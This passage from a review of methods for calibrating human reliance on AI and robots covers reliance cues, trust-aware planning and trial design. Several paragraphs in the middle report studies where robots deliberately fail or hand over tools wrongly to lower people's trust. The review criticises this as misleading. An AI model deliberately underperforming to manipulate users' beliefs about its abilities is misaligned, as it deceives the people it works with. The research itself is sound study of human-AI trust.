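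The method failed when the network wrongly predicted what the user would do. One participant chose the AI for three images in a row and saw it fail each time, then began typing the answers. Two images later the AI would have succeeded, but the participant didn't use it. Pred-RC had predicted about a 96% chance that the participant would choose the AI, with or without a cue, so it didn't show one. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network gave too much weight to the image's blue background, which usually meant that people would choose the AI, and too little to the AI's earlier failures.

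A bigger problem is that Pred-RC targets the wrong level of reliance. It is designed to make people choose the AI as often as the AI succeeds, but people should choose the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. Participants who typed the answers themselves were right 84.4% of the time. If the AI had a 70% chance of reading an image correctly, Pred-RC's target would be 70% reliance, which gives an average accuracy of 74%. Typing the answer for every such image would give 84%. This probably mattered little in the experiment, because the AI's estimated chance of success was usually close to 0 or 100%.

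Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that they left out the user's ability and the cost of showing a cue. Both are easy to add in principle. If $m$ is the user's chance of success alone, a cue that changes the probability of choosing the AI from $r_0$ to $r_1$ changes the chance of a right answer by

$$(r_1 - r_0)(p - m).$$

The program should show the cue only if this gain outweighs the harm of interrupting the user. In the successful example above, the cue saved some typing, but the gain in accuracy is only about 0.3 percentage points because the AI was barely better than the average participant. If the AI had only a 5% chance of success and a cue lowered reliance by the same 31 points, accuracy would rise by about 24 points.

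### Planning around trust

Pred-RC handles one task at a time, but a robot's behaviour now can affect how much people rely on it later. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, designed a robot that plans ahead. It can't observe trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible level of trust, updates these probabilities after each action the person takes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. This planning problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The reward is the team's score, so trust matters only because it affects what the person will do.

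Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people to estimate how trust in a robot changed after it succeeded or failed, and how trust affected the decision to step in. In their task, the robot cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. For each object, a person could let the robot pick it up or step in. If the robot succeeded, the team earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If it failed, the team lost nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. If the person stepped in, the score didn't change.

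They then tested the planning robot with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory. It picked up the bottles first, when people had little reason to stop it, and left the glass until last. A comparison robot ignored trust and started with the glass. People working with the planning robot stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory, and their teams scored significantly higher.

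Average trust changed in much the same way in both groups, but the planning robot did better because it left the biggest risk until after people had seen it succeed. A designer can use the same idea by giving new users easy tasks first, though this would encourage over-trust if the system were bad at the hard ones.

Chen and colleagues' abstract mentions that the robot sometimes fails on purpose to change people's trust, but it did this only in computer simulations. In both experiments with people, the robot always succeeded.

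For the simulations, the researchers assumed that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time, and they cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points so that failing with one lost little reward. The robot first reached for the can to test the person's trust. If the person did not intervene, the robot inferred that trust was high and then failed with the bottles on purpose, so that the person would probably step in when it reached for the glass. If the person stopped it at the can, the robot inferred that trust was already low and skipped the deliberate failures.

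The robot therefore lets trust fall when that helps the team. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximize trust. This shows that more trust can make a team do worse. How much the deliberate failures contributed is unclear, because the robot wasn't compared with a similar one that never failed on purpose.

Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a robot that sometimes failed on purpose. Their 65 participants watched videos of a robot arm passing dirty kitchen tools and decided whether to let it pass each one. The robot could safely pass a spatula, a whisk and scissors, but it always dropped the knife, which carried a 10-point penalty. A language model predicted whether people would trust the robot with each tool, and the robot used those predictions to plan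 its actions. If a participant let it pass the spatula and the whisk, the robot deliberately handed over the scissors by the wrong end.

With this plan, 28.1% of participants let the robot pass the knife, compared with 63.6% when it never failed on purpose. The average score was −1.88 with the plan and −4.24 without it ($p$ = .042). Of the 20 people who saw the deliberate failure, 18 took the knife themselves, compared with one of 15 people who had seen the robot pass the scissors properly.

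Those figures allow a rough estimate of the failure's value. It lowered the score by 2 points, since the robot lost 1 instead of earning 1. It also cut the share of people who let the robot pass the knife from 93% to 10%, which saved about 8.3 points on average. The failure would therefore have produced a net gain even if dropping the knife had lost only 2.5 points.

The same experiment shows that a program can easily mistake doubts about one object for distrust of the robot. Five participants took the whisk themselves, so the robot predicted that they would not trust it with the knife and offered the knife next. All five let it try. They explained that the whisk had a short handle, while the knife's handle was more like that of the spatula, which the robot had already managed.

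Deliberate failure is also hard to defend as a cue because it makes people think that the robot is worse with scissors or bottles than it is. A sentence such as "I can't hold knives safely" would lower reliance only where it should be lower, without losing any points. Chen and colleagues chose failure partly because their robot arm couldn't speak, a limitation that chatbots don't have.

### What planning added in the armour task

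Akash and colleagues used planning to decide how much information the robot should give. At the lowest level, participants saw the robot's report and recommendation. At the middle level, they also saw a bar showing how much danger the robot detected, and at the highest level, seven thermal images of the building were added. In most situations, the images were the most likely to move people from high to low trust, but they took time to study. In the model, people responded in about 0.7 seconds on average when their workload was low and 3.0 seconds when it was high.

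The program chose the level that should give the best combination of good decisions and fast responses. The designer could set how much each counted. When both counted equally, the program never showed the images and mostly chose the middle level. When decisions counted for 91% or 95%, it showed the images to people who very probably had high trust.

In two tests with 197 people in total, people made the best decisions when they always saw the images and were faster when they never did. The adaptive versions fell between these two fixed versions, letting a designer choose a trade-off between decision quality and speed. But showing the images at random in some fraction of buildings would probably also give results in between. The tests didn't include that comparison, so they don't show that estimating trust helped.

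The model may also have undervalued the images, because someone who looks at them can see when the robot is wrong and reject only that recommendation. In the model, the amount of information affects decisions only by changing how often people agree with the robot. A program that leaves out people's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones will undervalue informative cues and show them too rarely.

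### How strong a cue should be and when it should stop

In the model where users accept advice that clears a bar, the best strength for a warning depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The earlier user with $d = 1$ at first accepts 93% of wrong advice and 99% of right advice, and the AI is right in 70% of disagreements. The table shows the effect of raising this user's bar. Gains are per 100 disagreements, and one unit is the harm from wrongly rejecting one piece of advice.

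| Rise in the bar | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Gain, equal costs | Gain, wrong acceptance three times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 98% | +1.6 | +7.1 |
| 1.0 | 69% | 93% | +3.0 | +17.5 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 84% | +2.3 | +28.3 |
| 2.0 | 31% | 69% | −2.4 | +35.1 |
| 2.5 | 16% | 50% | −11.3 | +35.1 |

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally harmful, the best warning takes the user only to the break-even point found earlier, where they still accept 64% of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm, the best warning lowers that to about 23%. A designer who doesn't know how harmful each error is can't tell whether a warning is too strong.

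A mild first warning is also safer when the diagnosis is uncertain, but only because weakening a warning reduces $H$ by a larger proportion than $B$. If halving a cue's strength halved both, the threshold $H/(B+H)$ would stay the same. In the bar model, the first small rise is the most selective, so the designer can be less certain of the diagnosis when giving a weak warning than a strong one. A designer could therefore begin with a short reminder and add reasons or a forced pause only if the user keeps accepting wrong advice.

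A cue should stop once the reason for it is gone. Srinivasan and Thomason's cues did, because they appeared only when trust was below 5 or above 8. With fixed limits, though, a user whose trust moves between 4 and 5 will see the cue appear and disappear repeatedly. Thermostats avoid this by switching on at one temperature and off at another. A program could likewise start showing an explanation when trust fell below 5 and keep showing it until trust reached 6. Akash and colleagues' program sometimes changed the amount of information quickly from one building to the next, and they note that their model didn't account for how such changes might affect people.

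A cue should also stop once the user has learned when to rely on the AI. In one of Fukuchi and Yamada's examples, Pred-RC showed a high confidence score on the first image and nothing on the next three, which looked similar. The participant correctly chose the AI for all four. Of the 45 people who commented afterwards, 21 said they had used visual features such as a blue background to decide when to use the AI. People who have noticed such a pattern no longer need a cue for every case, though they will need one again if an update changes what the AI is good at.

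Finally, designers should stop using a cue that isn't working. If a user has seen several warnings and still accepts as much wrong advice as before, the user will probably just learn to ignore further ones. If the user has started rejecting more correct advice, the designer should withdraw the warning or replace it with one that gives reasons.

### Testing a cue before release

A designer can check most of this with a randomized trial:

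1. Measure how often the system and the users are right on a typical set of cases, with users answering alone. Estimate $q$ from their disagreements, and agree on $C_w$ and $C_r$ before seeing any results.
2. Randomly assign users to one of three groups. One gets no cue, one gets the cue when the program diagnoses over-trust or under-trust, and one gets the same number of cues at random moments. If random cues work just as well, the diagnosis adds nothing.
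3. Record acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice separately. Do this for users whom the program would warn and for users whom it would encourage, and apply the same diagnosis in every group so that the comparison is fair.
4. Continue for several weeks, and include a period when the system gets better or worse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* notes that researchers have paid less attention to how people's reliance changes after they see a system make a mistake.
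5. Put the measured changes into the cost-weighted rule, using the value of $q$ from real use. Release the cue only in the directions where it pays, after allowing for any users it drives away.

The trial has to be large because wrong advice from a good system is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 40%, each group needs about 385 decisions about wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, users are right 80% of the time, and the AI's errors are independent of the users' errors, only 8 cases in 100 involve a user who was right and an AI that was wrong. Each group would then need about 4,800 cases. It would need more if each user contributed many cases, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

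Designers can reduce that number by planting wrong advice, as many of the experiments did, but in a hospital they should plant it only in old cases with known outcomes. Planted errors also distort $q$, so designers should use such a test only to measure acceptance rates, and should measure those again after release in case people behave differently when errors are rare.
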